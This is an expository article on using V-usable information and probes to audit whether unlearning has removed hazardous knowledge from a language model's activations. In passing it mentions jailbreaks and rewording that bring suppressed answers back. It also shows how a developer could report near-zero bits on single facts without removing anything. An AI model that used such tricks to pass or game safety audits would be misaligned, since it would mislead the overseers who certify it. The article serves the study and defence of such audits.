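# V-usable information as a bound on the knowledge that restricted extractors can get from a model

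## Knowledge that is absent for some extractors and present for others

V-usable information, or predictive V-information, measures how much better a chosen set of predictors, V, can guess an unknown quantity when given some data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues introduced it in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) as a variant of Claude Shannon's information theory, which puts no limit on the computing power of whoever reads the data. V-usable information adds such a limit by restricting the reader to the predictors in V.

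V-usable information could help outsiders check a developer's claim that a language model no longer has some dangerous body of knowledge. If the model's internal activations carry close to zero V-usable information about the correct answers, then nobody who uses only the predictors in V can get much of the knowledge out of those activations. It is harder to say whether a measured value could certify this, because that depends on what the value means and how well anyone can estimate it.

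### Activations, unlearning and probes

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts what comes next. It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which mix in information from earlier text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both animals and sports, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. Activations are the vectors that these layers compute as the network processes an input. Anyone who has the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run the model and save its activations.

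Unlearning can mean changing a trained model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, or so that it no longer shows the influence of certain training data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the word for the second goal, which requires the changed model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the documents in question. Much of the work called unlearning has a looser goal. In WMDP, a benchmark of questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards, success means that the model answers fewer questions correctly. There is no exact list of documents to delete and no retrained model to compare with. Safety claims are mostly of this looser kind, since developers can seldom list every text from which a model learned about weapons.

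The looser goal also makes it easy to conclude that a model lacks knowledge when it has only stopped giving the answers. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which such a model gave the answers again after someone reworded the prompt, trained it a little more on other data, or just stored its weights at lower precision.

An extractor is any person or program that tries to recover an answer from a model's activations, outputs or weights. Extractors differ in what they can access and how much effort they can spend, so a claim that knowledge is gone can be true for one and false for another. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) defines levels of forgetting by the attackers they withstand. A model that merely stops producing the forbidden text under ordinary prompts is safe from attackers who can send only such prompts. At the intermediate level, the knowledge is weaker in the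 model's internal representations but not gone. True forgetting would have to hold against every attacker, including one with the weights, which the survey describes as an open challenge.

Extractors that read activations have had mixed results. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), decoders trained on the activations of unlearned models recovered content that no longer appeared in the models' outputs. A different readout in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) detected knowledge that models were only hiding, but after some unlearning it fell to about its level for unknown items.

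The usual tool for reading activations is a probe, a predictor trained to guess a label from them. The experimenter collects inputs with known labels, records the activations for each, fits the probe on some of this data and tests it on the rest. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to studies in the 2010s that tested whether a layer's activations reveal properties such as a word's syntactic category or the length of the sentence. The simplest common version is the linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector and converts it into a probability. A probe can also be a neural network with many layers.

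### Counting ignorance in bits

A probe answers with a set of probabilities, for example 80% yes and 20% no. The standard score for such an answer is log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the true answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. It is 0 bits for a probability of 1, 1 bit for one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and about 3.3 bits for one tenth. Lower is better, and confident mistakes produce a high loss.

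Entropy is the lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach on an uncertain quantity when it has no further data. For a fair coin the best forecast is 50/50. It loses exactly 1 bit on every toss, so the entropy of the coin is 1 bit. Now take a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The best forecast is 90/10, which loses 0.152 bits on each head and 3.322 bits on each tail, and the average is

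0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits.

Any other forecast does worse. A 50/50 forecast loses 1 bit per toss, and an overconfident 99/1 forecast loses 0.677 bits on average, because it loses over 6 bits on each of the rare tails.

The biased coin also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of knowledge. Someone who always calls heads is right 90% of the time without learning anything from any toss. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) makes this objection to comparing datasets by accuracy, since the accuracy of a predictor that extracts nothing depends on the frequency of the most common label. Subtracting the loss with the data from the loss without it gives such a predictor a score of zero on every dataset.

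### An auditor with two thousand questions

Suppose a developer runs an unlearning procedure on a model and announces that the model has lost its knowledge of some hazardous part of virology. An auditor with access to the weights has 2,000 yes/no questions on the subject, with answers that experts agree on. She has chosen the questions so that half of the answers are yes. She runs the model on each question and records the activation vector for the last token, always at the same layer. This gives her 2,000 pairs, each with an activation vector, X, and the correct answer, Y.

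Without the activations, the best possible predictor on a balanced set of questions gives both answers equal probability and loses 1 bit per question. Next she lets a chosen set of predictors see the activations and records the lowest average loss any of them achieves. The V-information from the activations to the answers is, roughly, the reduction in loss. If the lowest loss is 0.35 bits before the unlearning and 0.98 bits after it (the figures are invented), the V-information falls from 0.65 bits per question to 0.02, and the developer would like to present the second number as proof.

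The questions represent the body of knowledge, so everything she measures is an average over such questions. A different label would change what the audit measures. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train linear probes to predict from the activations whether a text belonged to the data that the developer wanted to remove. This label suits a deletion request under privacy law. For hazardous knowledge the answers matter more, since the attacker wants to know how something works, not which document the model read.

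### Why Shannon's measure is too strict

The natural first thought is to allow every possible predictor. The difference between the two losses then becomes Shannon mutual information, written I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y) is the entropy of the answer and H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains once X is known. If this were zero, no extractor of any kind could learn anything about the answers from the activations. The trouble is that it is almost never anywhere near zero. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with intercepted messages that an opponent has encrypted. In the exact version of their example the cipher is RSA and everybody knows the public key, the half of the key pair that anyone may use to encrypt. A reader with endless computing time could encrypt every possible plaintext with that key until one matched the intercepted text. So the ciphertext settles what the message says, and its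 mutual information with the opponent's plans is exactly that of the plaintext. If the message is equally likely to order an attack or a retreat, that is a full bit. Yet no practical reader gets anything from it, and the usable information for such a reader is about zero. (The public key matters here. With a one-time pad, where a secret random key as long as the message hides it, the ciphertext alone holds no information even in Shannon's sense.)

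Activations are in much the same position as the ciphertext. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if every sentence produces distinct activations, which they considered a mild assumption, the activations hold exactly as much Shannon information about any property of the sentence as the sentence does. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this assumption for standard decoder-only transformers, the architecture of most current language models, in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. Under the conditions of their theorem (random starting weights, smooth components, a finite number of ordinary gradient steps), two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same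 activations. Deliberate choices such as quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarse grid, can break the guarantee.

The auditor cannot use the Shannon test to distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that has lost it or never had it. Each of her questions has one right answer and its own activation vector, so a predictor with no limits could use a list that pairs every vector with the right answer. Its loss would be zero, and the mutual information would be the full bit. The same holds for a model with random weights that has never been trained on a sentence about viruses. Unlearning usually consists of more gradient steps, so there is little reason to think it would change the result.

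The comparison with encryption fails in one respect, because undoing RSA takes too much computation for practical readers, whereas recovering the question from activations is fairly easy. Nikolaou and colleagues describe an algorithm that recovers the prompt one token at a time. For each position, it computes the activation that each candidate token would produce after the tokens already recovered, and keeps the candidate that matches. This requires the activations at every position. Recovery from the last position alone is possible in principle, but there is no efficient method for it yet. The algorithm recovers only the question, so an extractor who uses it to read a virology question must still get the answer from the model or supply it themselves.

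### The proposal

Cryptographers solved the same difficulty decades ago by limiting the adversary. In the computational model of Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, which *Formalization of security* (2026) describes as the basis of most modern cryptographic proofs, a scheme counts as secure if every adversary with bounded resources has only a small chance of breaking it. V-information adds a similar limit to information theory. In the RSA example, it is about zero for the ciphertext and higher for the decrypted text, although the Shannon information is the same for both.

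The proposal for auditing a model follows this pattern. The auditor fixes a family of extractors, measures how much information about the answers that family can use in the activations, and requires the amount to fall below a threshold, say 0.02 bits per question. If the model passes, the auditor can claim only that, on questions like these, no predictor in this family can use these activations to cut its average loss by more than 0.02 bits. That claim is worth little until we know which family to fix, how the measured information changes when the family grows, and whether anyone can bound it from above.

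The choice of family determines which extractors the certificate covers. Linear probes take little compute and are easy to analyse, but a certificate against them does not cover a determined attacker, who will train a larger probe. If the family includes all predictors, the measure becomes Shannon's and every model fails. The useful families lie somewhere between, but there is no obvious place to stop, and researchers have disagreed about how complex probes should be. A common view held that simple probes are better because they are less likely to learn the task themselves, while Pimentel and colleagues argued for always using the best-performing probe.

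A larger family of extractors never does worse at guessing from the activations, and it can do much better. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the answer is yes exactly when the signs agree. No linear probe can beat a coin flip, because each number alone is unrelated to the answer, so the V-information for linear probes is exactly zero. A network with one small hidden layer gets every answer right and extracts the full bit. The activations held the answer in a form that linear probes could not use, and an auditor who measured only with linear probes would not have known it was there.

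The last difficulty is that a trained probe gives only a lower bound on V-information. V-information depends on the best predictor in the family, and the probe an auditor trains may not be the best. Pimentel and colleagues work this out for the Shannon case, where any probe's expected loss exceeds the true conditional entropy by an amount that reflects how far the probe's probabilities are from the correct ones. A high score therefore proves that some information is present, but a low score may only mean that the training went badly. Certifying that information is absent requires an upper bound. In cryptography, that bound comes from a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Ordinary unlearning procedures do not rest on such a problem, so the auditor has to get the upper bound from statistics. Xu and colleagues show that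 this is possible in principle when the family is simple enough relative to the number of samples.

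## Definition and basic properties of V-information

The auditor's 0.02 bits is the lowest loss that predictors in V reach without the activations minus the lowest they reach with them. Xu and colleagues define a predictor f as a function that takes either a value x of the data or the symbol ∅, meaning "no input", and returns a probability distribution over the possible answers. They write f[x](y) for the probability that f assigns to the answer y given x. In the virology audit, x is an activation vector and y is yes or no, so f[x](yes) might be 0.8. The set of all such functions is Ω, and V is a subset of Ω.

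Two quantities describe how uncertain the answer Y remains for someone who can use only V:

H_V(Y|∅) = inf E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[X](Y)]

E is the average over inputs and answers, and "inf" is the infimum over all f in V, the lowest value that the loss either reaches or comes arbitrarily close to. Some families need the second half of that definition, because a probe can sometimes keep improving as its weights grow without ever arriving at a best setting. The first quantity is the V-entropy of Y, the second is the conditional V-entropy, and V-information from X to Y is the difference:

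I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X).

The two searches are separate, and a different predictor may come out best in each.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) adds the condition that both infima be finite, which could fail if every predictor in V sometimes gave the true answer zero probability. It also points out that V-information describes the best predictor in the family, not a deployed system. In its example, two systems have one bit of V-information each, but one classifies every case correctly and the other gets half wrong.

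### The option to ignore the input

A subset V of Ω is a predictive family only if it meets a condition that Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. Whenever some predictor in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a predictor that outputs P for every input, including ∅. Anyone who uses V can therefore choose to ignore X.

The definition of V-information requires that probes be able to ignore their input and still make any forecast they could make without it, because otherwise the measured information could be negative. For example, take probes that read a single number x and forecast yes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)) for some weight w, with no constant term. With no input, they may make any forecast. Suppose that 90% of the answers are yes and that x is +1 or −1 by a coin flip unrelated to the answer. Without x, the best forecast is 90% yes, which has an expected log loss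 of 0.469 bits. With x, the best weight is w = 0, which forecasts 50% yes and has a loss of 1 bit. The difference is −0.531 bits, although an irrelevant number should provide zero information. Adding a constant term fixes this, because a probe with w = 0 and a constant of about 2.2 forecasts 90% yes for every x.

Most probes in use meet the condition. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, show this for a neural network with one hidden layer, which can ignore an input if the weights that read it are zero. They also replace the symbol ∅, which stands for missing data, with a constant such as a vector of zeros. According to Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, most neural models qualify if training can change all of their weights. An auditor whose probe is a partly frozen pretrained network would have to check whether it meets the condition.

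Optional ignorance ensures that V-information is never negative. If a predictor in V forecasts P without input, V also contains a predictor that forecasts P for every x. These two predictors have the same loss, so the lowest loss achievable with X is no higher than the lowest achievable without it.

V-information is zero when X and Y are independent. For any value x, the forecast f[x] is also available without input, and independence makes its expected loss the same in both cases. That loss is therefore at least H_V(Y|∅). This holds for every x, and hence on average, so X cannot reduce the loss. Since V-information cannot be negative either, it is zero.

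Both results concern the true quantity, computed over the whole distribution. An estimate from a finite sample can fall slightly below zero, so Zhang and colleagues, who use V-information to look for flaws in datasets, treat estimates under 0.01 bits as if nothing was learned. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) note in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that single examples can also contribute negative amounts. The converse of the independence result is false, since X and Y can be dependent even when the V-information is zero.

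### Special cases

V-information becomes Shannon mutual information when V is all of Ω. The proof splits the expected loss of a forecast f[x] for a given x into the entropy of Y given that x and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra loss from forecasting f[x] instead of the true conditional distribution. The divergence is never negative and is zero when f[x] is the true distribution. Ω contains the predictor that returns the true distribution for every x, so the lowest expected loss is H(Y|X).

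Suppose the answer has finitely many possible values and V can make any fixed forecast, as linear probes with a constant term can (at least in the limit of large weights). Then H_V(Y|∅) is the ordinary entropy of the answers, which is 1 bit for the auditor's balanced questions. H_V(Y|X) cannot fall below H(Y|X), because V is a subset of Ω. V-information therefore lies between zero and the Shannon information, and between 0 and 1 bit on her questions.

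The other standard case is linear regression. Here Y is a vector of d real numbers, and each predictor forecasts a Gaussian distribution whose variance is fixed at ½ in every direction. Only the centre of the Gaussian may depend on x, and it must be a linear function of x. The density of such a forecast with centre m is π^(−d/2) · e^(−‖y−m‖²), so with natural logarithms the loss is

‖y − m‖² + (d/2) ln π.

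The loss is squared error plus a constant. Without input, the best centre is the mean of Y, and the expected squared error is the trace of the covariance of Y, meaning the sum of the variances of its coordinates. With input, the best centre is the least-squares regression of Y on X, which leaves some residual error. The constants cancel in the subtraction, and the result is

I_V(X → Y) = tr(Cov(Y)) − residual error = R² · tr(Cov(Y)),

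where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. "Linear" has to allow a constant term here, or the family would fail optional ignorance in the way the probe above did. Xu and colleagues leave the term out when they state the result but include it in a later bound on estimation error.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) objects that the factor tr(Cov(Y)) makes V-information depend on the unit of Y. Suppose Y is a temperature with a variance of 4 in degrees Celsius, and a regression explains half of that variance. The V-information is 2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). In Fahrenheit the variance is 3.24 times as large and the V-information is 6.48 nats, although the regression is equally good. Shannon information does not depend on the unit. If X and Y are jointly Gaussian, it is 0.35 nats in both cases, well below the V-information. The objection is sound for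 numerical targets with a fixed noise level. It does not affect an audit with yes/no answers, where there is no unit to change and Shannon information is an upper bound on V-information.

### Older entropies built from losses

Others defined uncertainty by the loss of the best available decision before Xu and colleagues did. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, DeGroot (1962) studied how to choose experiments that reduce expected uncertainty, using a general uncertainty function with Shannon entropy as a special case. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) defined the generalized entropy of a distribution as the lowest expected loss that any available action can achieve against it. Log loss gives Shannon entropy, and squared error gives the variance. If a wrong guess has a loss of 1 and a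 right one has a loss of 0, the entropy is one minus the probability of the most likely outcome, or 0.1 for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) defines the generalized conditional entropy as the lowest expected loss for a decision maker who observes X and may use any rule to turn it into an action. Statisticians call this the Bayes risk.

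V-information restricts which prediction functions an observer may use, and Xu and colleagues present this as their main departure from earlier work. They write that earlier researchers considered only a few special sets of functions, chosen for theoretical purposes, whereas their own set is meant to represent an observer with bounded computing power. They add that the older entropies are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data because the functions can be arbitrarily complex.

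The mathematical step is small. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* also treats machine learning as a decision problem in which the action is to pick a predictor from a permitted class. If the class is V and the loss is log loss, the generalized entropy of that problem is exactly H_V(Y|X), which machine learning researchers had been minimizing for decades. The new contribution is mostly to treat the limits of the class as part of what "information" means and to work out how the resulting measure behaves.

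### Direction matters

Shannon mutual information is symmetric, so X provides as much information about Y as Y does about X. V-information generally is not symmetric. For example, let V be the log-linear predictors, which extend the linear probe to any number of possible answers by computing a weighted sum plus a constant for each. Suppose X is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability, and Y is 1 when X is not zero and 0 otherwise. The V-information from X to Y is zero, because the best predictor gives X a weight of zero. The V-information from Y to X is about 0.92 bits, which equals the Shannon mutual information between them.

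To predict X from Y, a log-linear predictor needs only one distribution for yes and another for no, and it can approximate the correct ones arbitrarily closely. Without Y, the uncertainty about X is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. With Y, it is zero when Y is no and 1 bit when Y is yes, an average of 0.667 bits, so the V-information from Y to X is 0.918 bits. To predict Y from X, the predictor would have to give yes a higher probability at both ends of the scale than in the middle. It can't, because a weighted sum of one number can only rise or only fall as X increases. The best weight on X is therefore zero, and so is the V-information from X to Y. The Shannon information is 0.918 bits in both directions.

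One-way functions from cryptography give a more extreme example of this asymmetry. A one-way function h is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to invert. If V contains every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, then V-information from X to h(X) is far larger than from h(X) to X. Xu and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry to find out which genes regulate which others, since regulation has a direction. On simulated data for 20 genes with 660 data points, V-information with cubic polynomials as the family identified the regulatory links better than four estimators of Shannon information did.

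For an audit, the relevant direction is from activations to answers, because an extractor has to predict the answers from the activations. How well the answers predict the activations doesn't matter to someone trying to learn virology from the model.

### Computation can create usable information

By the data processing inequality, Shannon information satisfies I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t, so processing X cannot increase its information about Y. This holds because anyone who can predict Y from t(X) can predict it equally well from X by computing t first. The argument assumes that the combined predictor, which computes t and then makes the forecast, is permitted. That is always true when every predictor is permitted, but it may be false when only those in V are.

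The data processing inequality can fail for V-information because V is restricted, not because of the log loss. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026) proves the inequality for any loss with a finite set of actions, provided that the decision rules are unrestricted. The inequality also holds for V-information if V contains every predictor formed by applying the transformation and then a predictor in V. For example, a linear transformation of the activations followed by a linear probe is also a linear probe, so an extractor limited to linear probes gains nothing by rotating or rescaling the activations first, but a non-linear transformation can help it a great deal.

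Decrypting an RSA message is the standard example. If X is the ciphertext, t the decryption function, and V a class of language-processing functions that cannot decrypt, then

I_V(t(X) → Y) > I_V(X → Y) ≈ 0,

V is a set of functions, and the definition of V-information does not depend on whether anyone could find the best one. If V included a program with the private key written into it, the ciphertext would have high V-information even if its readers did not have the key. V-information can therefore overstate what readers are able to extract, which is the safer error in a security audit.

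Xu and colleagues found the same effect in video. They generated 20-frame sequences in which two handwritten digits move by fixed rules. Because the motion is deterministic, every pair of frames has the same Shannon information, so it can't be used to order them. When the family was PixelCNN++, an image-generating neural network, V-information differed between pairs, and a procedure that linked the most mutually predictive frames could recover their order as long as they were fewer than nine frames apart.

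Xu and colleagues call this failure a violation of the data processing inequality, as do Frey and Ethayarajh. Zhang and colleagues, who include Ethayarajh, write that it is not a violation, because processing only makes existing information more usable. The disagreement is over words, since the inequality remains a theorem about Shannon information and the corresponding statement about V-information is false.

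Hewitt and colleagues describe how a language model "constructs" V-information by turning text into representations from which simple predictors can read off properties such as a word's part of speech. An auditor who finds zero V-information at one layer has not shown that it is zero at the next, because the computation between them may lie outside V.

### Two bits and their product

The earlier case of two random signs, whose agreement no linear probe could detect, is small enough to check by hand. Let the signs be x₁ and x₂ and the label be their product, Y = x₁x₂, which is XOR in another notation. The two labels are equally common, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit.

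A log-linear predictor computes the score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and assigns probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to Y = +1. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m = Yz is positive when the score has the same sign as Y. There are four equally likely cases.

| x₁ | x₂ | Y | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −w₁ − w₂ + b |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −w₁ + w₂ − b |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | w₁ − w₂ − b |

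The four margins add up to zero for any choice of weights. The loss is a convex function of the margin (its graph curves upward), so the average loss over the four cases is at least the loss at the average margin. The average margin is zero, and the loss there is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Setting all the weights to zero achieves this lower bound, so H_V(Y|X) = 1 and I_V(X → Y) = 1 − 1 = 0.

If the product x₃ = x₁x₂ is added as a third input, a predictor that puts weight w on x₃ and ignores the other inputs has margin w in all four cases. Its loss is log₂(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.452 bits for w = 1 and 0.0097 bits for w = 5. The loss approaches zero as w grows but is positive for every finite w, which is why the definition needs an infimum. The conditional V-entropy is therefore 0, and the V-information is the full bit.

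The third input is a function of the first two, so adding it left the Shannon information at 1 bit. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make the general point in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that a representation encoding Y in a highly non-linear form can hold much total information about Y but little that a linear predictor can use.

The example also shows that zero V-information does not always mean the information is hard to extract. The log-linear family gets no usable information about the product of the two signs from the signs themselves, just as a reader who cannot decrypt gets none about a message from its RSA ciphertext. Experts believe that recovering the message without the key is computationally infeasible, whereas computing the product takes a single multiplication.

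## Whose knowledge is measured: the model's, the question's or the probe's

V-information is defined for any pair of random variables, including pairs that reveal nothing about what a model knows. An auditor who reports V-information therefore has to make sure that the value depends on the model, which it doesn't in two simple cases.

### A single fact has no entropy

Suppose she cares about one fact, the founding year of the World Health Organization. X is the activation vector for a question that offers 1948 and 1949 as answers, and Y is the right answer, which is always 1948. With no input at all, some predictor in the family can forecast 1948 with a probability as close to 1 as anyone likes, so H_V(Y|∅) is zero. H_V(Y|X) is no higher than that and cannot be negative, so

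I_V(X → Y) = 0 − 0 = 0.

The result is zero both for a model that always answers correctly and for one that saw nothing about the WHO in training. Someone who wants to know the year is uncertain about it, but V-entropy measures how much Y varies, and here Y is constant. A developer could therefore test hazardous facts one at a time and truthfully report zero bits for each without unlearning anything.

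Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by treating the fact itself as random. If the WHO could have started in either year, and the training texts would have reported whichever was true, then the answer Y is uncertain and the trained weights θ depend on it. An unlearning procedure U fully removes the fact if and only if I(U(θ);Y) = 0, which means that a different answer would not have made the final weights predictably different. They limit this definition to questions that are practically impossible to guess, because people can rule out some answers without knowing the fact, such as the WHO being a million years old.

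An auditor cannot compute this from one model, since the other history never happened. She cannot use the weights alone as X either, because they are the same for every question and a constant carries no information. The randomness has to come from drawing questions from a list, as in her virology audit, and her estimate then measures only the knowledge that appears in the activations. Deeb and Roger point out that probes get low accuracy on models treated with RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs activations on hazardous prompts, although jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) still work on the same models.

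### Answers that the probe supplies

A list of questions has the opposite problem. Suppose the list has two questions, one with the answer yes and one with the answer no. For any model that gives them different activations, a linear probe can separate the two vectors with a loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the V-information is a full bit.

Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how far this goes, in a theorem that *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) restates. Take N points in d dimensions in general position, which means that no set of d or fewer of them is linearly dependent. There are 2^N ways to label the points yes or no. A linear separator through the origin can produce

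2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)]

of them, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A constant term acts as one more input that always equals 1, so it adds one to d. The four pairs of signs whose product no linear probe could predict have N = 4 and, with the constant, d = 3. The formula gives 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings, and the two missing ones are the product and its opposite. With the product as a third input, d is 4 and the count rises to 16.

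Whenever N is no larger than d, the sum includes every term and the count is 2^N. Many mid-sized language models have activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. On 1,000 questions, a linear probe on such vectors can fit any answer key, including one made of coin flips, even if the activations come from a network with random weights. Once every question is on the correct side, scaling up the probe's weights pushes the loss towards zero. If half the answers are yes, the V-information over that list is exactly 1 − 0 = 1 bit, with no estimation error. The auditor's 2,000 virology questions are also fewer than 4,096, as is the whole of WMDP, the hazard benchmark, which by Deeb and Roger's counts has 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

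Real activations might not be in general position. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) warns that the assumption usually fails for arbitrary data and feature maps. With fewer questions than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any answer key as long as no activation is a weighted sum of the others, which an auditor can check by computing the rank of the activation matrix. If 1,000 activations lay in a 300-dimensional subspace and were in general position inside it, a linear probe could fit fewer than one in 10^35 answer keys.

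Both failures come from predictors that already contain the answers. With one question, such a predictor needs no input, so the activations appear to contain no usable information. With a thousand questions, it needs the activations only to identify the question, yet they appear to contain all the answers.

### New questions about other facts

The usual defence against memorisation is to fit the probe on some questions and test it on others. On a random network, a probe that has memorised 1,000 answers does no better than chance on new questions, and its confident mistakes push its loss well above 1 bit, so the estimated V-information is below zero. With this test, the auditor treats her list as a sample and estimates V-information for a much larger population of questions, too large for a linear probe to memorise.

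The new questions must not share facts with the old ones. Deeb and Roger found two questions in WMDP about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, and another two that ask what "grunts" are in a hacking tool called Covenant. A probe fitted on one question of such a pair could answer the other by memorizing the shared fact. They used an automatic similarity measure to remove close pairs, and also removed questions that test a skill. This left 785 of the 3,260 questions, although most of the discarded ones were not really duplicates. For MMLU, a general exam benchmark, they grouped the subjects into ten categories and kept each category on one side of the split.

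Deeb and Roger concede that this does not extend to capabilities such as coding, where it is hard to find two sets of tasks that share little. Roger is more hopeful in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post announcing the paper. He argues that writing Python requires knowing its syntax, which developers could remove like any other information. He may be right about removal, but his argument doesn't show how an auditor could split knowledge of Python into two independent sets.

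### True and false statements

A probe fitted on some facts can help with others only if the activations mark right answers in the same way for all of them. An auditor can look for such a mark by turning each fact into two statements, such as "The WHO began in 1948" and "The WHO began in 1949", and letting Y be whether the statement is true. Half of the statements are true, so H_V(Y|∅) is 1 bit whatever facts the auditor picks, even for a single fact, whose answer has no entropy on its own. The two statements differ only in the year, so a probe cannot get the label from the topic or the length of the sentence.

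Pairing each true statement with a false one does not stop a probe from memorising. Five hundred facts make 1,000 statements, and Cover's count applies to them as before, so the auditor still needs new facts for the test. Both statements about a fact must go on the same side of the train-test split, because a probe that has memorised the true one could use it to reject the false one. The false statements also have to be plausible. If they contain absurd dates, the probe can score well on any model with a rough idea of history.

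True/false labels test whether a model recognises the right answer, which is easier than recalling it. They are the safer choice for an audit, since an extractor who can list the candidate answers can try them one by one.

### Facts drawn at random

An experimenter can make the alternative histories in Deeb and Roger's definition real by inventing the facts. For their Random Birthdays data, they generated random names and gave each a random year of birth (Aidan Li, for example, was born in 1965). They then fine-tuned a model on these facts (trained it further on a small dataset) and tested it with multiple-choice questions that offer four years. If the order of the options is random, the entropy of the answer is exactly 2 bits. If the question were open and the year were drawn uniformly from 64 years, the entropy would be 6 bits.

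If a model never saw the list of birth years, its activations are independent of them, so the V-information is zero for every family of probes, including the unrestricted family that gives Shannon mutual information. This holds when the probability is taken over all the lists the experimenter might have drawn. Once a particular list has been drawn, a probe can memorise it, so the auditor must still test on names the probe has not seen.

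Deeb and Roger checked whether the birthdays were independent of one another by taking a model that had never seen them, training it on some and testing it on the rest. The best accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 25% by chance. They estimated the sampling error at no more than 5.5 points, and the small excess may come from reporting the best of several training settings. Such data is easy to spoil, and an earlier version of theirs listed a few names twice with different birthdays. They noticed this only after a reviewer asked about duplicates, and correcting it changed their conclusion about whether retraining brings the facts back.

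Random facts are artificial in another way, because the model learns them in a short extra phase of training. Deeb and Roger suspect that changes made this way are superficial and easy to reverse, and they warn that testing on random facts made some unlearning methods look more robust than they were on knowledge from the original training. An auditor can use random facts to calibrate her probe, but not to measure what the model knows about viruses. The probe should find close to 2 bits in a model that knows the birthdays and none in one that doesn't.

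### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for each word's part of speech. They also built a control task by drawing one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random for every word in the vocabulary and using that tag as the label wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

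| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network memorises random tags nearly as well as it learns real ones. Dropout, the most popular way to keep probes simple, did not reliably help.

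A probe can reuse word labels from training at test time because the same words appear in both sets. The highest possible score on the control task is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. If an auditor gives every question a random answer and tests on questions about other facts, the control score will be at chance and she will learn nothing new from it. She needs a control for whatever appears in both her training and test sets. If fifty questions mention the same virus, she could give each virus a random label and see how well the probe learns it.

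*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits its control to the data in this way. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning (copying that activation vector into another run) will succeed. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only the position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average gain in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

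Pimentel and colleagues object that the best possible model for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a pure memoriser that guesses the most frequent tag for new words. No real language task is like this, since a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that the control score depends only on the probe. A probe that worked by prompting the model reached 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the worst of the probes compared by selectivity, but the paper's other tests showed the opposite. Activations that make a word easy to identify also make its random tag easy to memorise, so part of the control score comes from the activations. Hewitt and Liang also saw signs of this. ELMo's second layer gave slightly lower accuracy than the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity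 (31.4 against 26.0), which they explained by the word's identity being easier to access in the first layer.

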